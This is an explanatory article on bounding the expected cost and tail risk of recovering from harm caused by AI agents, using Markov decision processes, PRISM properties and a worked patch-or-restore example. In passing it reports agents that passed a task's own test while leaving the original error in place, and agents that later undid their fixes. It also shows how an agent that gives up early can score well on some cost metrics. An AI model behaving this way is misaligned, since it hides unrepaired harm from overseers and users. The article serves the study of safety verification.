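# Bounding the cost and time of recovering from harm: expected values and tail risk

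## Recovery from harm as a random cost

In AI safety and the engineering of dependable systems, recovery from harm means returning a system from a state in which it has done damage to one its operators can accept. The damage might be a corrupted database, a payment sent twice or a service that no longer responds. Recovery takes time, money and labour, and usually nobody can say beforehand how much, because repairs succeed or fail partly by chance. The cost can therefore be treated as a random variable, a quantity with many possible values and a probability for each. A promise that recovery "will not cost too much" must specify which feature of that distribution it limits, such as the average or the chance of exceeding a budget. These two measures can lead to very different judgments, because a repair with a low average cost may still take a week or more one time in a hundred.

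The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, programs built on language models that act through tools. They edit files, change customer records and send messages, and the effects persist after the agent moves on. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a real error and restarted 12 models from them. The best model completed 16% of its recoveries unaided, and 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

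### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that would back safety claims about AI with quantitative guarantees. The approaches share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A mathematical safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research areas.

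A specification can forbid a harm, cap its probability, or limit the cost of recovering once it has happened. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one language for writing such limits, probabilistic computation tree logic, which formalises statements like "the system reaches a safe state with probability at least 0.99". They exclude open-ended evaluations of the world from specifications because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to optimise further. A requirement to recover within ten hours with probability at least 0.98 can be completely satisfied, unlike an open-ended requirement to recover as cheaply as possible.

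The certificate is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% for a ten-step recovery and about 61% for a 500-step recovery. The model therefore offers the least assurance about long recoveries, which are the ones a tail bound is about. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive accuracy does not establish safety by itself, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For example, a repair route may appear to have a low cost because the model has missed the way in which it fails.

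### States, actions and a running total

Suppose an agent has corrupted the records of an online service. The *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what can happen next, such as which records are wrong, whether a backup exists, and how deep the damage goes. If the system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state, it is a *Markov chain*. If someone also chooses an *action* in each state, such as trying a patch or restoring the backup, and the action affects both the next state and the cost of the step, it is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action based on the present state and possibly the history.

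Recovery starts in a harmed state and ends when the system first enters the *recovered set*, the states that count as having recovered. Each step on the way has a cost of zero or more. The *recovery cost* X is the sum:

X = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

where c₁ is the cost of the first step after the harm and T is the number of steps until the system first reaches the recovered set. If it never gets there and costs keep accruing, X is infinite. Once somebody fixes the policy, the probabilities in the model determine the whole distribution of X. Change the policy and the distribution changes too, so a bound on recovery is always a bound on a system together with its way of repairing itself.

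Earlier formal work mostly set deadlines for recovery and did not model chance. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) treats resilience as the ability to reach a SAFE state within k steps of any BAD one. It also points out that BAD need not mean "not SAFE", since a half-repaired service can be neither. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) likewise requires a system that has dropped to its minimum level of safety to return to a better one within an explicit recovery period t.

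The closest model to the one above is an older MDP from *Synthesis of Optimal Resilient Control Strategies* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2017). It has error, repair and operational states, with costs attached to the error and repair states. The motivating example is degraded software. An operator can clear the caches, which is quick; run maintenance, which takes longer but succeeds more often; or restart everything, which is slow but always works. A policy is resilient in this model if, after every error, it recovers within cost R with at least a stated probability, and recovers eventually with probability 1.

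A small example of theirs shows why a policy may need to depend on the history. One repair action works half the time. Another always works but leaves the system in a state that produces nothing of value. The budget allows two tries, and the probability of recovery within budget must be at least 4/5. Trying the unreliable repair twice succeeds with probability only 3/4. The best resilient policy tries the unreliable repair first and, if that fails, tries it again with probability 4/5 and uses the reliable one with probability 1/5. Its chance of recovery within budget is 1/2 + 1/2 × (4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5) = 4/5. The policy has to randomise, and its choices have to depend on how much of the budget has been used.

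### What counts as recovered

Calculating X requires first defining the recovered set. Widening the set cannot raise X, because the system reaches a larger set no later than a smaller one inside it. A developer could therefore meet almost any bound on recovery cost by defining recovery loosely enough.

The loosest test of recovery is whether the state looks the same as before. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, study agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and they split each state into a visible part and a hidden part. An agent may restore an identical screen while a configuration file stays altered. Their stricter criterion requires that the same later actions lead to the same outcomes from the recovered state as from the original one. They check this by replaying the rest of a previously successful task, and they also require the visible screens to match.

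Restoring the exact starting state may be the wrong goal. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer add to it, then rolled the file back to its saved copy. The rollback restored the original bytes but erased the second writer's work in every trial. A three-way merge, which compares both edits with the saved copy, preserved the later work when it was in a separate paragraph and left the file unchanged when the two edits overlapped. Some effects may also have spread beyond what the agent can restore. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out.

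Correcting an error and completing the original task are also separate outcomes. Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent has corrected the error, left protected data intact, succeeded at the original task and, where there is a user, told the user about the error. In 18 customer-service situations for which they had demonstrated a fix, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 10 errors but completed no recoveries, while GPT-6.1-sol completed 13. Conversely, in one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place.

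Defining X as the cost until the recovered set is *first* reached ignores later relapses. In one environment in their data, 57 runs by open-weight models with repair guidance corrected the error, and 10 of those runs later undid the correction, but this definition counts all 57 as recovered. To exclude relapses, the modeller has to define the recovered set so that the correction must last, for example by admitting only states in which it has survived to the end of the task.

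Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, also restrict how an agent may recover. Their example is a document with an approved version A and a newer version B that failed a check. An agent that resumes from B and later repairs it ends with a valid document, but the final document doesn't show that the agent started from a version the rules had excluded. They propose an explicit, testable contract for long tasks. The system must distinguish a saved state from a state fit for reuse, decide whether and how to continue, carry out only that decision, and keep the evidence while limiting repeated attempts. In an MDP, most of this restricts which actions the policy may take. Their tests are small file exercises with rules supplied in advance, so they show that the distinction can be checked but give little evidence of how often it matters in practice.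 The contract also allows a correct refusal, in which the agent stops and hands over to a person. Whoever writes the bound decides whether a handover belongs in the recovered set, and if it does, giving up at once may have the lowest recovery cost.

Some harms are impossible to recover from. *SecondChance* demonstrates a fix for 57 of its 129 errors, proves from the software's own code that 15 have no fix, and leaves the other 57 undetermined. For the 15, X is infinite under every policy unless the definition of recovery is loosened. Even when a fix exists, an agent may not find it. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 were never corrected by any model under any condition.

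Waghmare and Sufi define five reversibility classes for the actions of AI agents. The right-hand column below lists a corresponding statement about X for each class. These statements are an interpretation and not part of their scheme.

| Class | Criterion | What it implies for X |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Nothing to recover |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | A known way back exists |
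| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | X has a known ceiling |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | No ceiling, or none that the agent controls |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another effect beyond recall | X is infinite |

The classes limit the range of X but don't specify its distribution. Recovery from an R3 action might take an hour in 999 cases out of 1,000. Waghmare and Sufi describe their labels for 536 tools as drafts. One reviewer, a co-author working with AI assistance, approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft.

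### What counts as cost

Recovery time is the easiest cost to measure, but it is seldom the only one that matters. A quick restore can still lose a day of orders. Database engineers therefore set separate targets for time and data loss. The recovery-time objective limits how long an outage may last, and the recovery-point objective limits how much recent data the system may lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, observes that research on agent memory has not adopted these terms.

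Even when cost is measured in a single unit, people can disagree about what to count. Dokme and colleagues record agent calls, tokens, exchanges with the simulated user and money spent, all counted from the moment after the error. In one situation GPT-6.1-sol, told where the error was, fixed and reported it in 14 calls; given a repair plan, it asked the user first and needed 18. The four extra calls could be counted as part of the cost of recovery or separately, as the work of getting the user's consent. Dokme and colleagues report costs next to outcomes so that a run that gives up early is not mistaken for an efficient recovery. They also report the work up to the first correction, but only for runs that reach one. An average over those runs alone would make a repair method look better than it is, because it leaves out the runs that never reached a correction, where X is largest.

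Recovery also burdens the people affected in ways that elapsed time does not measure. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgments in which people compared pairs of written recovery plans for scenarios where an agent had caused harm. They also collected ratings on eight attributes: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, side harms, communication and respect for the user's autonomy. Three attributes had a clear effect on which plan people chose. With the other attributes held fixed, an extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, and lowered them by about 27% for comprehensiveness.

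People's preference for quick, narrow fixes gives only limited support for a bound on time alone. Autonomy and communication counted for more in scenarios about mental health support, while speed counted for more in urban routing. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The raters also chose between descriptions of plans, without seeing what happens in the rare case, say one in a hundred, where the quick fix fails. A tail bound is meant to cover that case.

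Li and colleagues define good recovery by a score for the whole path, and look for the policy with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state. Two features of this definition matter for a bound. Li and colleagues count a state as safe once the harm has been put right as far as possible, so even an irreversible harm can end in "recovery". The expected score also doesn't measure how bad the worst paths are.

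A specification writer who wants one number therefore has to decide how to convert between kinds of cost, such as how many hours of downtime equal the loss of a customer's record. Otherwise, the writer can set a separate bound for each kind. Either way, each bound applies to a single X, so one example can serve for both.

### The running example: patch or restore

An agent has corrupted a service's records, and each hour until the service has recovered costs 1. Recovery means that the records are correct and the service is running. A full restore from the backup takes exactly 5 hours, including the time to re-enter whatever users have written since the backup. The agent can instead patch the records in place, making one attempt per hour. With probability 0.99 the damage is shallow, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. With probability 0.01 it is deep, and each attempt succeeds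 with probability 0.005. The agent cannot tell which kind of damage it faces. The first patch overwrites the backup, so the agent can choose only once, at the start.

As an MDP the example has four states, one of them the recovered state, and four rows of transitions:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, backup intact | Restore | 5 | Recovered: 1 |
| Corrupted, backup intact | Patch | 1 | Recovered: 0.49505; shallow damage remains: 0.495; deep damage remains: 0.00995 |
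| Shallow damage, backup gone | Patch | 1 | Recovered: 0.5; no change: 0.5 |
| Deep damage, backup gone | Patch | 1 | Recovered: 0.005; no change: 0.995 |

The chance that the first attempt works, whatever the depth, is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.49505. The corruption is in reversibility class R2 as long as the backup exists, because a known action repairs it at a known cost. After the first patch, that action is no longer available. The remaining repair eventually succeeds with probability 1, but its cost has no upper bound. It would also violate the last of Zhang and Liu's requirements, because nothing limits the number of attempts.

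For the restore, X is always 5. For patching, the chance that the service is still down after n hours is

P(X > n) = 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.995ⁿ

and the two terms behave very differently:

| Hours n | Still down, shallow damage | Still down, deep damage | P(X > n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0.995% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 24.75% | 0.990% | 25.7% |
| 5 | 3.09% | 0.975% | 4.07% |
| 10 | 0.097% | 0.951% | 1.05% |
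| 24 | under 0.00001% | 0.887% | 0.887% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.606% | 0.606% |
| 200 | effectively 0 | 0.367% | 0.367% |
| 500 | effectively 0 | 0.082% | 0.082% |

Most recoveries are quick, but the distribution has a long, thin tail. Patching takes less than the restore's 5 hours about 93% of the time. Over the first few hours, the chance of still being down roughly halves with each attempt. The decline then slows as deep cases make up more of the unfinished recoveries. They outnumber shallow cases from the seventh hour, and after ten failed attempts the probability that the damage is deep has risen from 1% to about 91%. By then the agent has good reason to restore from the backup, but it has already overwritten it. Between hour 10 and hour 100, the chance of still being down falls only from 1.05% to 0.61%.

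The last column resembles a small version of what safety engineers call a societal risk curve, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as the yearly frequency of adverse events of given magnitudes. A regulator could in principle limit the whole curve, but a bound usually limits one summary of it. Four such summaries are in common use.

The *mean*, or expected cost, is the probability-weighted average of X, which is 3.98 hours for patching. The *budget probability* is the chance that X stays within a given budget. For patching and a budget of 10 hours, it is 98.95%. The *quantile*, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest budget that is enough with a given probability. At 99%, it is 11 hours for patching. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes. For the worst 1% of patching outcomes, it is about 200 hours.

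The restore scores 5, 100%, 5 and 5, so patching is better on the mean and worse on the other three measures. The choice of level or budget matters as much as the kind of summary. At the 90% level, the patching quantile is 4 hours, compared with 5 for the restore, and with a budget of 4 hours the restore never finishes in time.

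## Computing the expected cost of recovery

Once a model is complete, programs called *probabilistic model checkers*, such as PRISM and Storm, can calculate the mean of X directly, without simulating any recoveries. They take a Markov chain or MDP and a property written in a formal logic, and work out whether the property holds or what value it has.

### Writing the bound

The modeller first attaches a cost to each state or transition. PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, a page of the program's manual, calls these numbers rewards, as the MDP literature does, but they can equally represent costs. In the running example, a patch costs 1 hour and a restore costs 5:

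```
rewards "hours"
  [patch]   true : 1;
  [restore] true : 5;
endrewards
```

A model can carry several named costs, so a specification can limit downtime and lost orders separately.

The *expected-reward operator*, written R, refers to the mean of one of these costs. Combined with F, for "eventually", it gives the mean cost until the system first enters a set of states. If that set is the recovered set, the result is the mean of X. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define the operator in two steps. Each path through the model has a cost, defined like X except that it is infinite whenever the path misses the target, even if costs stop accruing. Each policy σ then has an expected cost, the average over its paths. The query form of R returns the smallest or largest of these averages. The threshold form compares all of them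 with a limit x:

R≤x [F recovered] holds if E^σ[X] ≤ x for every policy σ

| Property in PRISM's notation | What it refers to | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `R{"hours"}min=? [ F "recovered" ]` | Smallest mean cost under any policy | 3.98 |
| `R{"hours"}max=? [ F "recovered" ]` | Largest mean cost under any policy | 5 |
| `R{"hours"}<=5 [ F "recovered" ]` | Mean cost at most 5 under every policy | True |
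| `R{"hours"}<=4 [ F "recovered" ]` | Mean cost at most 4 under every policy | False |

The threshold form requires every policy to meet the limit, so the limit of 4 hours fails: patching averages 3.98 hours, but restoring averages 5. The claim that at least one policy meets the limit has to be written as the negation of "every policy averages more than 4 hours". The right form depends on who will make the choices. If the designers will install the policy that the model checker finds, the minimum is the relevant number. If an agent whose behaviour nobody has verified will choose, only the threshold form covers whatever it does.

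R can also take a time bound, C<=t, and then gives the mean cost accumulated in the first t steps, whether or not the system has recovered by then. For patching, the mean over the first ten steps is 2.08 hours. Costs after the cut-off don't count, so a recovery that takes 200 hours contributes only 10 hours, as does an irreversible harm that costs an hour per step for ever. In an MDP, t counts steps, not hours. The running example models restoring as a single step, so the modeller has to split it into five one-hour steps to make C<=10 mean "in the first ten hours" for both repairs. With a time bound, the best policy may also depend on how many steps remain, which is never the case for the mean cost of reaching a target.

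A target can have more than one stage. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* covers the mean cost until one event has happened and then another. A specification could use this form to count the cost of recovery until the agent has corrected the error and then told the user, two of the conditions Dokme and colleagues set for a complete recovery.

### When recovery is not certain

In PRISM, an R query with F returns infinity whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1, even if only one case in a million is irrecoverable. PRISM's manual explains this as a design choice. A run that never reaches the target will usually keep accumulating costs, most obviously when the cost is time, and any chance of an infinite cost makes the mean infinite. In an MDP, the largest mean is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the smallest is finite only if at least one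 policy does. A user who gets infinity can confirm the cause by using PRISM to compute the probability of reaching the target.

Some errors in *SecondChance* have no fix, so the average recovery cost over the whole collection is infinite for every agent. That answer is correct, but it does not help compare two systems that both suffer some irreversible harms. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) describes two ways to get a finite number. The *conditional expectation* averages over only the runs that reach the target. The *partial expectation* averages over all runs but counts those that miss the target as 0.

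Both can make a bad system look good. The table below adds two worse behaviours to the running example. In one, deep damage is impossible to repair rather than slow to repair. In the other, the agent tries one patch and abandons the job if it fails.

| Behaviour | Chance of recovery | R with F | Conditional expectation | Partial expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch until it works | 100% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
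| Patch, deep damage beyond repair | 99% | Infinite | 2 | 1.98 |
| Patch once, then give up | 49.5% | Infinite | 1 | 0.495 |

The agent that gives up after one attempt gets the best score on both alternatives, even though it recovers less than half the time. A system that never recovers scores 0 on the partial expectation, which is the best possible score. A report of either number therefore needs to include the probability of recovery, and a specification needs a separate lower limit on that probability. For example, "recovers with probability at least 0.99, and takes 2 hours on average when it does" describes the third row accurately and excludes the fourth.

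Two other features of PRISM produce finite numbers with similar weaknesses. The R operator with C and no time bound adds up costs over the whole run, and the total stays finite if the run ends in states that cost nothing. If the modeller assigns no cost to the state after giving up, the one-attempt agent has a total of 1 hour. PRISM can also discount, multiplying the cost of each successive step by a further factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99, an irreversible harm at an hour per step costs 100 hours instead of infinity, and the mean for patching falls from 3.98 to 2.63. Most of that fall comes from the long recoveries, because discounting gives their late hours little weight.

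It is safe to condition the expected cost on the failure, but not on recovery. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) lists the expected cost of repair mechanisms, given that a particular failure has occurred, as one use of conditional expected rewards. Its definition allows only policies that complete the repair with probability 1 after the failure, so it cannot discard the runs that don't recover. X is a cost of this kind because it is counted from the harm onward.

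Conditional expectations are also harder to optimise. In a Markov chain, as Klein explained on a PRISM discussion list, it is enough to rescale the probabilities in each state according to the chance of meeting the condition, and then compute the mean as usual. In an MDP, the policy can also influence whether a run meets the condition. One example by Baier and colleagues has a state where the policy can either finish at once or add one unit to the total at an even risk of failing permanently. The policy with the highest conditional mean takes the risk up to r + 2 times before finishing, where r is the cost on a different branch, so the best decision depends on a part of the model that the run can no longer reach. Baier and colleagues also prove that comparing the highest conditional mean with a limit is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or likely.

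Planning researchers call a state from which the goal is unreachable a *dead end*. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the standard planning problem assumes there are none, and so excludes catastrophes such as an aircraft crashing in a storm. They define three broader problem classes that allow dead ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes dead ends for one policy from dead ends for every policy, and identifies the second kind by maximising the probability of reaching the goal. The fixable errors in *SecondChance* that no model corrected may be dead ends for the agents tested, but they are not irreversible harms, because a better agent could correct them and make the expected cost of recovery finite.

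### The stochastic shortest path problem

In an ordinary shortest path problem, a traveller chooses a road at each junction to minimise the total distance. In the *stochastic shortest path problem*, each choice determines only the probabilities of where the traveller arrives next, and the aim is to minimise the expected total cost of reaching the destination. Eaton and Zadeh formulated it in 1962 as a problem of pursuing a moving target. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) set out the standard theory and gave the problem its current name.

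Their theory depends on the idea of a *proper* policy, one that reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. For a model with finitely many states and actions, they require the following:

- Once the system is in the target it stays there and pays nothing more.
- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

The last two conditions concern policies that use the same rule at every step. The third holds automatically if every step outside the recovered set has a positive cost, because a run that never recovers then accumulates cost forever. The running example meets all three conditions.

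Under these conditions the least expected cost from each state, V(s), is the only solution of the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and V is 0 in the recovered set. The cost of an action is what it costs now plus the average of what remains afterwards, and the best policy takes the action with the lowest sum. For the running example there are three equations:

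V(shallow) = 1 + 0.5 V(shallow), so V(shallow) = 2

V(deep) = 1 + 0.995 V(deep), so V(deep) = 200

V(start) = min{5, 1 + 0.495 × 2 + 0.00995 × 200} = min{5, 3.98} = 3.98

Weighting the two kinds of damage by their probabilities gives the same figure, 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.98 hours. Patching therefore has the lowest expected cost, saving just over an hour on average compared with restoring.

The third condition can fail because of a modelling choice that looks harmless. Suppose the modeller counts only hours of repair work and lets the agent wait, at no cost, before choosing a repair. Waiting forever is then an improper policy that costs nothing. The equation for the start becomes V = min{5, 3.98, V}, and every number up to 3.98 solves it. A program that starts from 0 stays there and returns an expected cost of 0. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a similar example, in which a loop of zero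 total cost leaves the equation with infinitely many solutions. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) show in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* that when such loops exist, the usual algorithms may not converge to the right answer and an improper policy may be optimal.

For costs of zero or more, Forejt and colleagues describe transforming the model before solving it to remove zero-cost loops. Under the infinity convention, an agent that waits for ever then has an infinite cost because it never recovers. In the example, the answer returns to 3.98.

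### Solving the equation

For small models, *linear programming* gives an exact answer. Each state's value becomes a variable, and each action becomes a constraint saying that the value can't exceed the cost of taking that action. For the running example the program is:

maximise V(start) + V(shallow) + V(deep), subject to

V(start) ≤ 5

V(start) ≤ 1 + 0.495 V(shallow) + 0.00995 V(deep)

V(shallow) ≤ 1 + 0.5 V(shallow)

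V(deep) ≤ 1 + 0.995 V(deep)

Maximising raises each value until a constraint stops it, at 3.98, 2 and 200. Linear programming takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that it often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. One of these is *policy iteration*, which starts from any proper policy, computes its costs, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. Starting from the restore, it compares costs of 5 and 3.98, switches to patching, and stops.

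Most model checkers use *value iteration*, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) attributes this to the method's speed on large models. Value iteration starts every state at 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After k rounds, the values are the least expected costs over the first k steps, so if no cost is negative, they approach the true answer from below. The program usually stops when a round barely changes the values.

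Stopping when a round changes the values only slightly is unsound, because the remaining error can still be large. In the deep state of the running example, each round adds 99.5% as much as the one before. If the program stops when no value changes by more than 0.001, it runs for 1,380 rounds and the deep value is still 0.2 hours too low, an error 200 times the threshold. A relative threshold can do much worse. If the program stops when no value changes by more than 1% of itself, it runs for 82 rounds and gives the deep state a value of about 67 hours instead of 200. The mean for patching comes out at 2.65 hours, a third below the true figure. If restoring took 3 hours, this error would lead to choosing patching when restoring is faster. Slower recoveries need more rounds, so stopping too early tends to understate recovery times for the systems that take longest to recover.

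According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, the standard method in popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about ten years before that paper. Interval methods compute both a lower and an upper bound and stop when they are close enough. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gets both bounds from a single calculation. It splits the expected cost into the cost accumulated in the first k steps and the cost still to come, which is the probability that the run is unfinished after k steps multiplied by the expected remaining cost in that case. It bounds that remaining cost by dividing each unfinished state's expected cost over k steps by its probability of finishing within k steps, then taking the smallest and largest ratios.

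After ten rounds of patching, the expected time spent is 2.08 hours and the chance that recovery is unfinished is 1.05%. The ratios run from 2 for shallow damage to 200 for deep damage, so the mean lies between 2.10 and 4.17 hours. The interval is wide, but its upper end is below the 5 hours that restoring takes, so ten rounds are enough to prove that patching is faster on average.

A verifier can also check an answer without repeating the calculation. Suppose someone claims that patching has a mean cost of at most 4 hours from the start, 2 from shallow damage and 200 from deep damage. The verifier puts these numbers into the right-hand side of the equation for patching and gets 3.98, 2 and 200, none higher than claimed. A lemma by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis shows that any policy passing this test is proper, and it follows that its mean costs are no higher than claimed. *Fixed Point Certificates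 for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates on similar principles for any finite MDP. The paper proves the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, supplies a formally verified checker, and extends Storm to produce the certificates. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier, subject to the same caveat about the accuracy of the world model.

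### Reasons to bound the mean

Finding the policy with the lowest mean cost takes polynomial time, whereas the known exact algorithms for optimising quantiles and CVaR take exponential time in general, according to Piribauer and Baier. Forejt and colleagues ran value iteration on eight benchmark problems with between 166,016 and 1.87 million states. They computed probabilities of reaching a target, a calculation of the same form as the mean cost, and each problem took between a quarter of a second and about eleven minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. For a large recovery model, the mean may be the only one of the four summaries that is practical to optimise exactly.

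There is always a deterministic, memoryless policy that minimizes the mean cost of reaching a target. Such a policy is a table with one action per state, which engineers can read, test and install. The resilient policy in the earlier two-try example did not have this form.

Memoryless policies require the state to contain what the agent needs to know. In the running example, the hidden depth of the damage makes no difference because the agent has no choice left after the first patch. If the agent had kept a safe copy of the backup, its best policy would be to patch up to eight times and restore if every patch fails, which would take 2.12 hours on average. The agent could follow that policy without memory only if the state recorded the number of failed attempts.

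The strongest argument for using the mean is that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts depend on one another. A specification that allows 4 hours on average for recovery can therefore allot 1 hour to detecting the error and 3 to repairing it, and separate teams can verify the two parts. Quantiles do not add this way in general. Means also add across incidents, and an operator with many incidents usually cares about the total.

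For a single patch the standard deviation is about 28 hours, seven times the mean, so the mean is a poor prediction of how long any one recovery will take. Over 1,000 independent incidents, patching takes an expected total of 3,980 hours with a standard deviation of about 890, less than a quarter of the total. Restoring every time takes exactly 5,000 hours. Patching has roughly a one in eight chance of taking longer than that, but an operator that can tolerate the variation has good reason to patch.

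This reasoning holds only if the incidents are independent as well as numerous. If a single shared fault, such as the same bug in every copy of an agent, makes all 1,000 cases deep or all of them shallow, the expected total is still 3,980 hours. But the standard deviation rises to about 19,700 hours, because the recovery times no longer average out across separate incidents. The total is about 2,000 hours with 99% probability and about 200,000 hours with 1% probability.

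### What a mean bound implies for one incident

An operator who faces one serious incident wants to know how likely a very long recovery is. A limit on the mean does constrain this, through *Markov's inequality*. For a cost that is never negative and any threshold a above 0:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

At most a fraction E[X]/a of runs can cost a or more, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above E[X]. For patching, the chance of a recovery that lasts 100 hours or more is therefore at most 3.98/100, or about 4%. The true chance is about 0.6%.

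The 4% limit is the tightest possible when only the mean is known. A system that takes 100 hours to recover with probability 3.98%, and recovers at once otherwise, also has a mean of 3.98 hours and reaches the limit exactly. A certificate that covers only the mean can't rule out such a system.

The standard deviation doesn't tighten the limit at this range. Applying the inequality to X², whose mean is about 804 for patching, limits the chance of reaching 100 hours to 804/100², or 8%, which is weaker than the earlier result. Squaring gives a tighter limit only for thresholds above about 200 hours.

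For shorter budgets the mean gives almost no assurance. It shows only that the chance of patching taking 10 hours or more is at most 39.8%, while the true chance is about 1.2%. An operator relying on the mean alone would need a budget of 398 hours to conclude that at least 99% of patches finish in time, although the actual 99% quantile is 11 hours.

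## How a finite average can hide very long recoveries

Markov's inequality allows a system to recover in a few hours on average but occasionally take hundreds. How often that happens depends on how quickly P(X > x), the chance that recovery takes longer than x, falls as x grows. If it falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential, the tail is *light*. If it falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, the tail is *heavy*. The most familiar heavy tail is the *power tail* with exponent a, in which P(X > x) is approximately a constant times 1/xᵃ for large x.

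If recovery times have an exponential tail, adding a fixed number of hours to the time budget cuts the risk of overrunning it tenfold, whatever the original budget. With a power tail of exponent 1.5, the same reduction requires a budget 4.6 times as long. An exponential recovery that has lasted 100 hours has the same expected remaining time as one that has just begun. With the power tail, a recovery still unfinished at 100 hours is expected to take about 200 more, and one still unfinished at 200 hours is expected to take about 400 more.

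The exponent a also determines which averages are finite. The mean is the area under the curve P(X > x), and the mean of X² is the area under 2x P(X > x). When P(X > x) falls like 1/xᵃ, the first area is finite only if a exceeds 1, and the second only if a exceeds 2. An exponent between 1 and 2 therefore gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. Entropic risk, which depends on the average of exp(gX), is infinite for every heavy tail.

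### Finite models

Take a Markov chain with S states in which recovery is certain from every state. A proper policy that needs no memory produces such a chain in any finite MDP. From each state, some route of at most S steps leads to the recovered set. Its probability is at least q = p_min^S, where p_min is the smallest transition probability in the chain. Every block of S steps therefore completes the recovery with probability at least q, whatever happened before, and so

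P(still unfinished after kS steps) ≤ (1 − q)ᵏ

This decline is geometric, the discrete form of exponential decline. Each step has a bounded cost, so the total cost X also has a light tail. Strictly speaking, a finite model of this kind can't have a heavy tail.

The probability of a long recovery can still decline extremely slowly. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, proves that the quantile at level 1 − t is at most of the order of log(1/t) × S × (1/p_min)^S, where S is the number of states and p_min is the smallest transition probability. The paper also proves that some chains reach this exponential growth in S. Suppose a repair has ten stages, each of which works with probability 1/2, and a failure at any stage sends the repair back to the start once the remaining stages have run. Each round takes 11 steps and succeeds with probability 1/1,024. The chain has only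 about 20 states, but its 99% quantile is about 52,000 steps. With 20 stages and about 40 states, the quantile is about 101 million steps.

The mean is also large in that chain, at 11,264 steps for ten stages, so it indicates that recoveries can be long. For any single slow geometric distribution, the 99% quantile is about 4.6 times the mean. Recoveries can be very long despite a small mean when most runs are quick and a few belong to a much slower group. In the running example, the 99.9% quantile is 460 hours, about 115 times the mean.

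Between 10 and 100 hours, a range of budgets that an operator might consider, the running example's tail falls as slowly as a power tail with an exponent of about 0.24. A power tail with an exponent that low would have an infinite mean. The running example's geometric decline shows only later, because the chance that a deep case is still unfinished halves only every 138 hours.

### Starting again after every interruption

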